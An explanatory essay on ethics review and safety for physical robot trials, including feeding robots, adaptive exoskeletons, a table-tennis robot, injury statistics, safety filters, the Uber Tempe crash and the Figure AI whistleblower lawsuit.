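Some people cannot lean forward, so a feeding robot has to put the food into their mouths. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that can do this. The participants were two of the paper's co-authors, Aimee Whitneck and Benjamin Howe. Whitneck has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take a bite. Howe has a spinal cord injury and very little movement in his head and neck. After a practice meal, each had three meals at home over four days in January 2025, with approval from Cornell University's review board.

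Inside the mouth, the robot switched to a compliant controller, which lets a person push the arm away with little force. The fork's holder had a deliberate weak point that would snap under excessive force and leave only the fork tip in the mouth. The weak point protects a person who cannot press anything, and it works even if all the robot's software fails. Howe also used a soft silicone fork. Whitneck used a metal one at every meal, although the paper's safety section restricts transfers outside the mouth to silicone. That restriction may have been intended for transfers inside the mouth, but it is unclear which rule applied.

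The user and an experimenter each had an emergency stop. If the robot detected a face outside a set zone, such as a caregiver's behind the wheelchair, it switched to a safety state instead of trying to feed that person. The caregiver would be a bystander unless the team was also collecting data about them. Whitneck and Howe could change the robot's settings in ordinary speech through a language model, within limits the researchers had fixed beforehand.

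Those limits were not always fixed. Whitneck asked the robot to bring everything as close as possible, and the software set the distance to 7 centimetres, the nearest it allowed. This was still too far, so the experimenters lowered the safety limit to 6 centimetres during the meal. The change was probably harmless, and without it Whitneck might not have reached the food. Still, an approved plan ought to provide in advance for changes like this, which loosen a safety limit while a participant is eating.

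Jenamani and colleagues counted 18 interventions by experimenters over the six meals. A damaged marker on the mug caused four of them. It sent the arm to a position described in the log as seemingly random, and later made the arm bump the mug's handle. A network fault that intermittently blocked commands from the app caused seven of the other 14.

The paper describes its robot as meeting ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, but this is a self-assessment. For the maximum contact force, it cites ISO 12100, a general standard on machine risk, and ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard. These are a weak basis for limiting the force of a fork in the mouth of a man who can hardly move his head, since the current ISO 10218 excludes aids for physically impaired people.

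### People who cannot press a button

Both teams gave participants a way to stop the robot, but a participant's disability can make it unusable when it is needed. One of Nanavati and colleagues' participants controlled his phone by voice and could not give it commands while chewing. Ko clicked his mouth joystick by sucking on a straw, which is a choking hazard with food in the mouth. To send the robot away after a bite, he first had to move his head around the fork. Howe said he could not look at the screen while a tool was at his mouth.

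A committee should therefore ask each participant to show that they can stop the robot with the fork in place and something in their mouth. If they cannot, the team could reverse the control, so that the arm moves only while the person keeps giving a signal and withdraws or stops when the signal ends. The pinching machine in Magdeburg similarly had a switch that participants had to hold in position. If someone cannot hold a signal either, protection has to come from low force, soft materials, parts that break away and an attentive person with a reliable stop button.

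### Counting harm

The teams running the feeding trials reported their failures more openly than many robot researchers do, but they did not measure harm as a device trial would. Jenamani and colleagues sorted interventions into hardware, web interface, skills and personalisation, and none of these categories shows whether anyone was hurt. Their total of 18 leaves out an occasion when food moved away as Whitneck was taking a bite and somebody stopped the robot, which they logged as a "pseudo-intervention". Nanavati and colleagues sorted problems mainly by who solved them, so a stop button that failed appears in the same list as a badly placed plate. Both teams asked participants whether they felt safe, and all but one said they did. The other, whose meal included the failed stop button, gave a neutral answer.

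Ordinary studies of human–robot interaction usually report even less about injuries. The Common Rule requires unanticipated problems to be reported to committees and officials, but does not require anyone to publish them. The surveys of the field's papers described earlier looked for ethics approval and consent, not injuries. Farajtabar and Charbonneau (2024), in *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, call safety the field's foremost challenge and group the work on it into robot design, predicting what people will do, motion planning, and control. Work in all four areas aims to prevent injuries and would not show how often they happen. Anyone who tried to repeat Bessler and colleagues' review for handover studies would have to discard every paper that did not mention harm.

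A small study in which nobody is hurt is weak evidence that a robot is safe. If six people use a robot without injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a gait trainer breaks a bone in one patient out of 985, a trial with 41 participants has about a 96% chance of having no fractures. Researchers can find such rare injuries only by pooling many studies, in reviews or a shared register of incidents. For that, each paper would need to state how many people took part, how the team checked them for injuries and what it found, even if it found none.

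## Controllers that change during a trial

Researchers who pool data from different sessions to look for rare injuries assume that every participant was exposed to the same robot, or at least to robots that could hurt them in the same ways. This assumption may fail if the controller changes during the trial. Some changes only alter a number in a settings file, while others replace the whole program that moves the robot. Exoskeletons that adapt to their wearers and a robot that plays table tennis show how much these changes can differ.

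### Exoskeletons tuned to the wearer

An ankle exoskeleton pulls on the walker's heel as the foot pushes off the ground. The best strength and timing of the pull differ from person to person, so researchers search for them while the person walks, a method known as human-in-the-loop optimisation. In *Human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (2017), Zhang and colleagues used this method to find ankle settings that reduced each walker's energy use.

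*Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world* (Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop in detail. Four numbers define the pull on each step: the peak torque (turning force), when the peak comes, and how long the torque takes to rise and to fall.

1. The exoskeleton uses one setting for two minutes while the researchers measure the walker's breathing, which shows how much energy the walking takes.
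2. After eight settings, the software ranks them by energy use.
3. It takes a weighted average of the best settings and picks eight new ones at random from around that average.
4. The cycle starts again. After eight rounds, the person has walked for 128 minutes and tried 64 settings.

Slade and colleagues made the search four times faster by replacing the breathing measurements with a statistical model that compares a person's ankle movements under two settings and estimates which took less energy. The team had trained the model on earlier data from about 3,600 conditions, and it stayed fixed while the four numbers changed. Ten people then wore a portable version for an hour on a public pavement, walking in short bouts at different speeds. In a later test with their own settings, they walked 9% faster than in normal shoes and used 17% less energy to cover the same distance.

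Several limits held throughout. The software could set the peak torque between zero and 1 newton-metre per kilogram of body mass, and the peak had to come between 40% and 55% of the way through the stride. Another rule kept the exoskeleton from pulling while the foot was in the air. The motor could deliver at most 54 newton-metres. The shape of the heel lever made the cable lose its leverage as the foot pointed downwards, so the cable could not hyperextend the ankle whatever the software commanded.

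For a walker who weighs 70 kilograms, the software would have allowed 70 newton-metres, so the motor set the limit. Several participants reached that limit outdoors, and the search had not settled after an hour. If more torque saves energy, the software keeps raising the torque towards the limit, and the wearer may spend much of the session at it. A committee should ask whether a person can safely walk at the limit for an hour, not only whether they could survive a brief fault at that torque.

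The method also deliberately gives people poor settings so that the software can learn from them. Everyone in Slade and colleagues' trial had at least eight hours' practice with powered ankle exoskeletons, which probably made a stumble less likely. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues (2024) used a similar loop that changed the torque pattern every two minutes. Their participants were aged 65 and over, and a fall would be more serious for many of them than for a student.

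Newer work takes the wearer's opinion into account. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) based the tuning on the wearer's preference. In *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026) searched for hip settings that saved energy or felt comfortable. Three people each tried 24 settings for three minutes per setting and could rate their comfort once a minute. One was most comfortable with the exoskeleton switched off, but used the least energy when it bent the hip with nearly the strongest permitted assistance. Software that optimized only for energy would have moved this person's assistance towards the upper limit.

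Janwani and colleagues' software picked the first three settings at random from the whole permitted range, and two of the three participants had never worn the device. Every combination of settings in such a range has to be safe for a beginner, including combinations that no engineer would choose. The strength limit was 30% of the torque in the wearer's own hip, which a neural network estimated from sensors. If the network overestimates that torque, the limit will be too high, so a percentage limit also needs a fixed maximum in newton-metres.

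Tuning a controller to each person does not always help. *Human-in-the-loop Optimisation in Robot-assisted Gait Training* (2025) reports a two-day experiment in which software continuously adjusted the stiffness of a leg exoskeleton for six healthy people. The software appeared to settle on different values for each person, but their performance did not measurably change. A committee that accepts the extra risk of a changing controller should ask for evidence of a benefit.

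### A table-tennis robot that adapts to its opponent

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes matches between a Google DeepMind robot and 29 people, from beginners to tournament players. The robot won 13 of the matches. It was an industrial arm with six joints, on rails that carried it up to four metres sideways and two metres towards or away from the table.

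Its learned controller had two levels. The lower level consisted of 17 small neural networks, each trained in simulation for one kind of stroke, such as a forehand to the left or the return of a serve with underspin. The upper level picked a stroke each time the opponent hit the ball. During a rally, another network first chose forehand or backhand, and then handwritten rules shortlisted suitable strokes. The software drew one of these at random, favouring those with a good expected return rate and a high preference score.

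After each shot during the match, the software adjusted the preference score of the stroke it had used, according to whether the ball landed on the table. It also kept statistics on the opponent's weaknesses. The stroke networks and the forehand–backhand network did not change. Several forehand scores changed by half or more over three games, so the robot's choice of strokes could shift noticeably. The team reset the scores to the same starting values for each new opponent.

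Switching strokes mid-swing caused trouble because it left the arm in a position that the new stroke's network had not been trained on. The team therefore allowed only one choice of stroke per ball and started every stroke from the same pose. Testing each stroke separately would not have revealed this problem.

The reported safeguards for participants were mostly ordinary. Each player had a safety briefing, and staff stood by to run the robot and keep the player safe. If the robot went into a protective stop, nobody scored the point. A fixed limit kept the paddle from coming too close to the table, though its stated purpose was to protect the equipment. The arm also could not reach balls that landed close to the net. The paper counts this as a weakness, but it helped keep the paddle away from anyone who stayed on the far side of the table.

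The lower-level networks had changed a lot before these matches. Over three months, the team ran seven rounds of training for rallies and two for serves, with more than 50 opponents. After each round, it added the recorded balls to the training data and retrained the networks in simulation, so later opponents faced a new version. More people played against the changing robot than against the final one. The briefing the paper describes was for the final study, so a committee reviewing such a project should check that the earlier opponents get the same protection.

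A successor, *From Hitter to Player* (2026), also separates movement from strategy, but on a humanoid robot. A robot on legs has no rails to confine it and can fall over when it loses power, so the earlier arm's safety record would be little help in assessing those hazards.

### Four kinds of update

Changing the exoskeleton's four numbers, changing the table-tennis robot's preference scores, and retraining between rounds all update a learned controller. The more an update can change how the robot moves, the less the earlier risk assessment covers.

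Of the ways a controller can change, selecting among fixed skills leaves the most of the earlier safety assessment valid. If the engineers measured the speed, reach and force of every stroke, those measurements still hold when the robot changes which stroke it uses most. The measurements must include strokes that the robot seldom uses. During the 29 matches, the table-tennis robot used one of its rally strokes for only four balls and another for 349. The matches provided almost no evidence about the rare stroke, yet the scores could lead the robot to use it often against a future opponent. The assessment must also cover the transitions between skills. If these conditions are met, a tested skill doesn't need testing again when the team adds another. D'Ambrosio and colleagues point out this advantage over a single large network, which would need a full set of tests whenever its parameters changed.

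The earlier assessment still covers tuning within bounds if the engineers assessed the whole range and not just the typical setting. With four parameters, there are 16 ways to set each one to its minimum or maximum, and a team can try them all on a test rig before anyone puts the exoskeleton on. The worst combination may still lie between those extremes, for example where the torque peaks just as the wearer is least steady. The assessment stops applying when somebody widens the range, as the Cornell team did when it let its feeding robot come closer to a participant's face during a meal.

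Retraining between sessions can change any movement the robot makes. The old assessment still covers the hardware, such as the arm's weight and reach, the strength of its motors and the emergency stop. It also covers any speed or force limit that the learned controller cannot alter. But it no longer shows which postures the robot will use or how it will respond to an unusual person. The team does have time between sessions to test the new version with nobody in reach.

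A recent experiment shows how little such a test may reveal. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, had language models write the control program for an elbow exoskeleton and revise it after each trial. The models could change the program's whole logic, which goes further than adjusting a network's parameters. The only participant, a healthy 20-year-old man, curled a dumbbell, lifted a box and carried a 17.5-kilogram bag of water. Five models each wrote a program for each task and then reviewed it, which led to 14 revisions, so he tried 29 versions in all.

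Before he tried each version, software ran it on sequences of joint positions resembling recorded ones and checked that it ran quickly enough and produced valid numbers. These checks did not show whether he could straighten his arm while the program was running. Four of the 15 starting programs passed them but kept him from finishing the task. Three of the four interfered so much when he lowered the dumbbell that he could not complete three curls. After one revision he could finish every task, though he was still highly dissatisfied with six of the programs.

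Retraining during a session leaves no time to test the new controller. After 40 minutes, the participant may be working with a controller that nobody has tried, and the old assessment covers only the hardware and the limits outside the controller. D'Ambrosio and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot needed six hours of real-world training to learn to rally with one person. They trained in simulation instead, mainly because training with people was too slow. Faster learning methods would remove that obstacle but would not make training with people safer.

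A sudden change in behaviour can itself be a hazard. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which unexpected robot movements made people jerk involuntarily. People quickly got used to the robot's motion. A participant who has relaxed around one version of the controller may therefore be poorly prepared for the next, especially if nobody mentions the change.

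### Counting injury-free sessions

Suppose a robot injures someone in a fraction *p* of sessions, and the sessions are independent. The chance of getting through *n* sessions without an injury is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, at least one injury would have been more than 95% likely. Solving the equation gives

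*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is poor for a handful of sessions but good for about 30 or more.

| Sessions without injury | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If none of the 29 table-tennis players was hurt, the true injury rate could still be about 10%. Three games with the same person are not independent, so counting the 87 games instead of the players does not justify lowering this upper bound to about 3%. If the danger comes from a player's height or habit of leaning over the table, the second and third games add little information.

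The number of controller versions matters in the same way. If a team completes 300 sessions without an injury and everyone met the same controller, the upper bound on injury risk per session is about 1%. If the team used ten versions for 30 sessions each, the bound for each version is about 10%. For a version used in only one session, without injury, the bound is 95%.

The 300 sessions still show that the average injury rate across the ten versions is probably below 1%, but a single version could be much more dangerous than that. If nine versions are harmless and the tenth injures someone in one session out of 15, the average rate is about 0.7%, and there is a 13% chance that all 300 sessions pass without an injury. The next participant will encounter the tenth version if it is the newest.

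Pooling sessions is justified when they measure the same risk, even if the controller changes during them. In the table-tennis matches, the robot began against every opponent with the same scores and the same rule for changing them. The 29 matches were therefore 29 trials of one adaptive procedure, and the team could pool them to estimate how often that procedure injures similar players. If the scores had carried over from one opponent to the next, each match would have changed the controller, and the last player would have faced a version that no earlier player had tested.

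A team can also pool results from different versions of a controller for a particular hazard if something outside the controller determines the risk. For example, if a mechanical stop limits how far an exoskeleton can bend the ankle, every session tests that stop, whichever version is running. The team cannot pool the same sessions for stumbling, because that risk depends on when the controller makes the exoskeleton pull. The team should write down the hazards for which it will pool results before it sees them. An injury with one version should count against all of them until somebody knows the cause.

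Lowering the bound on a retrained version's injury risk to 1% would take another 300 sessions without an injury. A team that retrains every night cannot do this, and exposing 300 people to each version would hardly be ethical. So most of the evidence that a new version is safe has to come from parts of the robot that have not changed.

### Independent safety layers

The simplest independent safety layer is a cap. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the software applied two fixed limits to every command from the generated program, so the torque could not exceed 9 newton-metres or change faster than 55 newton-metres per second. The same limits applied to all 29 versions, so nobody had to understand the generated code to know the highest torque it could command.

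Whether a cap is low enough depends on the wearer. The exoskeleton was strong enough to hold up a two-kilogram dumbbell 30 centimetres from the elbow by itself, which takes about 6 newton-metres. A healthy young man can push against 9 newton-metres, but a patient with a weak arm might not be able to. The second limit also let the torque climb from zero to its maximum in about a sixth of a second, too quickly for most people to react.

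For a robot arm, the natural limits are on speed and force, calculated with formulas like those in ISO 10218. Hamad and colleagues describe a module that uses human injury data to keep the arm's movements within safe limits. They combine it with one that keeps the chance of startling a person within a preset range.

Another kind of layer is a monitor that watches the learned controller and switches to a simple backup when something goes wrong. The backup might only brake the arm or move it slowly back to a resting position, so engineers can test it thoroughly. The monitor must switch while the backup can still succeed. If the handover arm needs 25 centimetres to stop, the monitor must switch at least 25 centimetres before the gripper reaches the edge of the forbidden zone. To do this, the monitor has to calculate continually where the arm would end up if the backup took over at that moment.

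Ma and colleagues' software included a basic monitor. If the program crashed, ran too slowly or let the elbow pass an angle limit, the software stopped calling it and tried to command zero torque from the motors. This is a reasonable backup for an elbow exoskeleton on a healthy man. But someone who cannot stand without a leg exoskeleton could fall if its torque dropped to zero, so the backup would have to keep supporting them or lower them into a seat.

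The third approach is a filter, which changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller. Engineers often build it around a control barrier function. This is a measure of the remaining safety margin, *h*, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter accepts a command *u* in the state *x* only if

ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α *h*(*x*)

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change under that command, and α is a positive constant the engineers choose. The condition lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, where it may not shrink any further.

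In the handover study, *h* could be the distance from the gripper to the volunteer's face minus 30 centimetres. With α set to 2 per second, the gripper and the face may approach each other at up to 1 metre per second when *h* is half a metre, and up to 0.2 metres per second when *h* is 10 centimetres. If the learned controller commands a faster approach, the filter substitutes the nearest command that meets the condition. The rule does not cover the volunteer's hand, so the arm can still deliver the cup.

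The face can also move. If the volunteer leans forward at half a metre per second when the margin is 10 centimetres, the arm has to retreat at 0.3 metres per second to keep the approach within the limit. The guarantee holds only if the robot always has a command that satisfies the condition. If the engineers had set α to 4, the arm could approach at 2 metres per second from half a metre away, and it would then have to brake at 8 metres per second squared to stay within the condition. An arm that takes 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second can manage less than half of that, so the filter would have allowed it into a state where no command could satisfy the condition.

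### Hazards that the layer misses

A safety layer can act only on hazards that it can sense and that somebody has specified. Ma and colleagues tested this by having the participant drop the bag of water early in the task. With the program they tested, the exoskeleton kept helping him lift after he dropped it. The layer received the elbow's angle and speed and the state of the motors, but no signal that his hands were empty. Its list of faults did not include continued lifting, and the torque could stay under the cap throughout.

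The table-tennis robot tracked the ball and the player's paddle. A filter built on those measurements could keep the arm away from the paddle, but it could not detect a player leaning over the table to reach a short ball. The team also limited how close the robot's paddle could come to the table, but this protected the table rather than the player.

Some hazards have little to do with the commands that a safety layer checks. The lever behind the heel of Slade and colleagues' exoskeleton was long enough that people going downstairs had to take care not to hit the previous step with it, and no torque limit would detect that. Leg exoskeletons have also caused fractures in people with spinal cord injuries, and a torque sensor cannot measure the strength of the wearer's bones.

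The layer may also be less independent than its name suggests. In Ma and colleagues' set-up, the generated program and the software that limited it ran on the same computer. If that computer freezes, the command for zero torque may never reach the motors. A committee should ask whether the limits also exist in the motor electronics, and whether the generated code could overwrite them. Mechanical limits, such as the heel lever's loss of leverage, still work if the computer freezes, and code cannot overwrite them.

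It is useful to ask the team for a table that lists every hazard in the risk assessment, the sensor that would detect it and the limit that would then apply. If no sensor would detect a hazard, the team needs another form of protection, such as padding, a barrier or a member of staff with a hardwired stop button. After an update, the team can use the table to check whether the new version could cause harm that it doesn't list.

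## Company tests: the Tempe death and the Figure AI lawsuit

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a factory-fitted automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians, but this system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

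The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and camera footage. It published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### From detection to impact

The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour (71 km/h) when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 107 metres ahead. The software tracked her from then until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

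| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
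| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its classification and its earlier positions. Each time Herzberg's classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object that had not moved. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It had no rule that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be crossing the road. It could predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only after consistently classifying them as a pedestrian.

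The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash and held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her until the delay had ended. The software could then brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

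Without the one-second delay, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 miles per hour. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but it could increase the braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking therefore took 1.4 seconds to build up, longer than the car had left before impact. After the crash, Uber allowed the braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 miles per hour.

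The best chance to prevent her death came earlier, when the software still had several seconds to predict her path. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software that kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. In the simulation, the car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. Uber was testing its own fix, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test, but it is consistent with the recorded data.

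Volvo's automatic braking system might also have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements, and the system avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also tested a standard car of the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

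Uber had technical reasons for switching the Volvo system off. Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Engineers solved both problems after the crash, so Uber could have kept this protection by delaying testing until they were fixed.

### The operator and Uber's safety management

The operator had placed her phone near the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her more slowly.

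The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also concluded that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Her conduct broke the company's rules, but a safety plan that depended on constant attention would have been weak even if she had followed them.

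Uber's test cars originally carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, the company gave both jobs to the driver, partly so that it could run more cars. This removed the person most likely to notice that the driver in the Tempe crash was looking away. A camera still filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Finding 18 violations with so few checks should have prompted a systematic review.

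The division that ran the tests employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety but had no experience in it. The company trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but the software it put on the road did not properly account for them. A written risk assessment would have shown that the operator was the only protection against this hazard.

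Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, but the software kept changing, so those trips were weaker evidence about the version in use that night. Few of them are likely to have tested what the car would do when someone crossed in front of it in the dark while the operator was not looking.

Herzberg was crossing illegally, and a blood test found a high level of methamphetamine. The investigators listed her impaired crossing as a contributing factor. But she had never agreed to help test a car, and it is foreseeable that some people on a city street will misjudge traffic.

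The woman who died was a bystander, and the operator was an employee. Neither was a research participant under the Common Rule, which did not cover a company developing its own product with its own money. The people most like participants were passengers Uber had offered free rides in earlier tests. Uber stopped carrying passengers in November 2017, and after that the tests put only its employees and other people on the road at risk.

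In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Arizona's oversight

Arizona did not review Uber's plans before the tests began. A 2015 executive order allowed automated cars on public roads as long as somebody inside or outside each car could direct it if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it did not have to submit anything.

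California required companies to report crashes and to obtain a permit, which they could get only after training their operators and testing the car in controlled conditions. Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary review after Herzberg's death. A company that wanted to test above 25 miles per hour there needed either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. All six companies that applied had to supply more information before they received a permit, which suggests that the reviewers assessed the applications. According to the NTSB, though, no comprehensive study had examined whether state rules like these made testing safer.

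Federal oversight was also voluntary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. Sixteen developers had submitted one by late 2019, while California alone had issued 62 permits for tests with an operator.

The investigators recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them. They also urged Arizona to require companies to explain in an application how they would manage crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the application before testing began. This process would resemble an ethics committee's review, except that it is prompted by the hazard and protects people whether or not they have agreed to take part. Twenty months after the crash, Arizona had not introduced it.

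Uber changed more than the state did, through measures that had all been available before Herzberg's death. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it used two operators, a camera that sounded an alert when the driver looked away, and a one-mile loop with a limit of 25 miles per hour. It also set up a safety department independent of the development team.

### Gruendel v. Figure AI

In the Figure AI case, the people at risk were mainly employees. The company builds humanoid robots for workplaces and homes. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots were dangerous.

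Figure denies this. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court", according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. The account below gives Gruendel's allegations, which no court has found to be true. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reported on 6 December 2026 that none had been tested at trial.

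Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, risk assessments or system for reporting incidents involving the robots. The only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. He says the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer initially approved his safety plan but disliked putting product requirements in writing. He also alleges that executives showed investors a fairly comprehensive safety plan and later weakened it.

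According to the complaint, in July 2025 he measured how hard the company's Figure 02 robot could hit. He alleges that it moved at superhuman speed and struck with twenty times the force at which pain begins. By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The fracture comparison is more informative because pain thresholds vary widely across the body.

An impact test measures how badly a robot could hurt someone, not how likely it is to do so. Another of Gruendel's allegations concerns likelihood. He says a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee standing beside it and punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash about six millimetres deep in the steel door. He feared there had been other near misses, which the company had no system to track.

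He says he told the chief engineer to move staff away from the robots immediately and pressed for an emergency stop. The complaint alleges that Figure at first cooperated on the stop, then more or less abandoned it. It also alleges that the company removed a safety feature because somebody disliked how it looked. A humanoid may fall when it loses power, which could explain some hesitation over the stop, but that risk would also be a reason to keep people at a distance.

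DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by a French law firm, dates Gruendel's dismissal to 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings. Gruendel says the company told him the reason was a "change in direction". He also says he received a raise of $10,000 a year and a note of praise the day after the impact tests. If documents confirm this, they will weaken the claim of poor performance, but they would not show how dangerous the robots were.

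The verdict may not show whether Figure's robots could fracture a skull. One of the California laws Gruendel relies on protects employees who report what they *reasonably believe* is a violation of law, so he could win without proving that a robot would have fractured anyone's skull. Even if his measurements were correct, Figure could win by proving that it had another reason to dismiss him.

More people are probably exposed now than when he left. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Adcock spoke in November 2026 of "well over a thousand" robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff.

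### Legal protection for staff who test robots

OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on employers' general duty to remove recognised serious hazards. To prove a violation, it must also show that the employer could feasibly have reduced the hazard.

The word "recognised" matters when a robot is new, because an employer can say that nobody knew how an experimental controller would behave. A written warning from the employer's own safety engineer makes that defence much harder. This is good for staff, but it also gives a careless company a reason to avoid written warnings.

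California runs its own workplace-safety programme and goes further by requiring employers to have a written injury-prevention programme, with procedures for identifying hazards, correcting them and investigating injuries. If Gruendel's account of his first week is accurate, an inspector could begin by asking Figure for that document. But inspectors do not normally approve robot tests in advance, and they often arrive only after a complaint or an injury. Fines are also small for a company that investors valued at $39 billion. In 2025 the federal maximum was $16,550 for one serious violation and about ten times that for a wilful or repeated one.

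Workers' compensation pays for medical treatment and part of the lost wages after an injury at work, even if no one is proven to be at fault. In exchange, employees usually cannot sue their employer for negligence. A factory worker injured by a robot can often still sue the robot's manufacturer. At a robotics company, the employer is usually also the manufacturer, so an injured tester may lose that option too.

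A research participant can leave at any time without penalty, but under federal law an employee can refuse a dangerous task only in narrow circumstances, such as when there is a real danger of death or serious injury and no time to call an inspector. An employee who thinks a robot has become slightly less predictable since an overnight update would probably not qualify.

Staff who report a hazard have some protection against retaliation. Under the federal workplace-safety law, they must complain to OSHA within 30 days, and only the government can take the employer to court. California lets employees sue on their own. DDG explains that one of the state laws in Gruendel's case presumes retaliation if the employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, though the employer can rebut this. These laws compensate people who speak up but do not require anyone to fix the robot.

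### Injury records and public registers

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 robot-related deaths in a national census of fatal work injuries. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of the deaths. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers must send to OSHA. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries in 54 accidents, mainly amputated fingers and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 27 injuries in the other 23 accidents, mostly fractures to the legs and feet.

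An average of fewer than two deaths a year is low for a country with hundreds of thousands of industrial robots. But neither study could calculate the risk per hour near a robot, because the records do not show how long people worked beside one. Both studies could also find only cases whose reports mentioned a robot. Most of the robots were conventional factory machines, often behind fences. The totals are poor evidence about the risk from a humanoid that shares a room with the engineers changing its software.

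The severe-injury reports cover only hospital admissions, amputations and the loss of an eye, so they omit an employee who goes home with a bruised shoulder. They also omit most employers in states that run their own safety programmes, including California, where Figure is based, so even a fractured skull at Figure would probably be missing from the federal data that Sanders and colleagues used.

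The alleged refrigerator incident would appear in neither dataset because nobody was hurt, but it would still be one of the most useful events for a safety engineer to record. If a robot throws ten uncontrolled punches and one hits somebody, an injury register contains only that one. A near-miss register contains all ten, so the company could investigate after the first punch instead of waiting for an injury.

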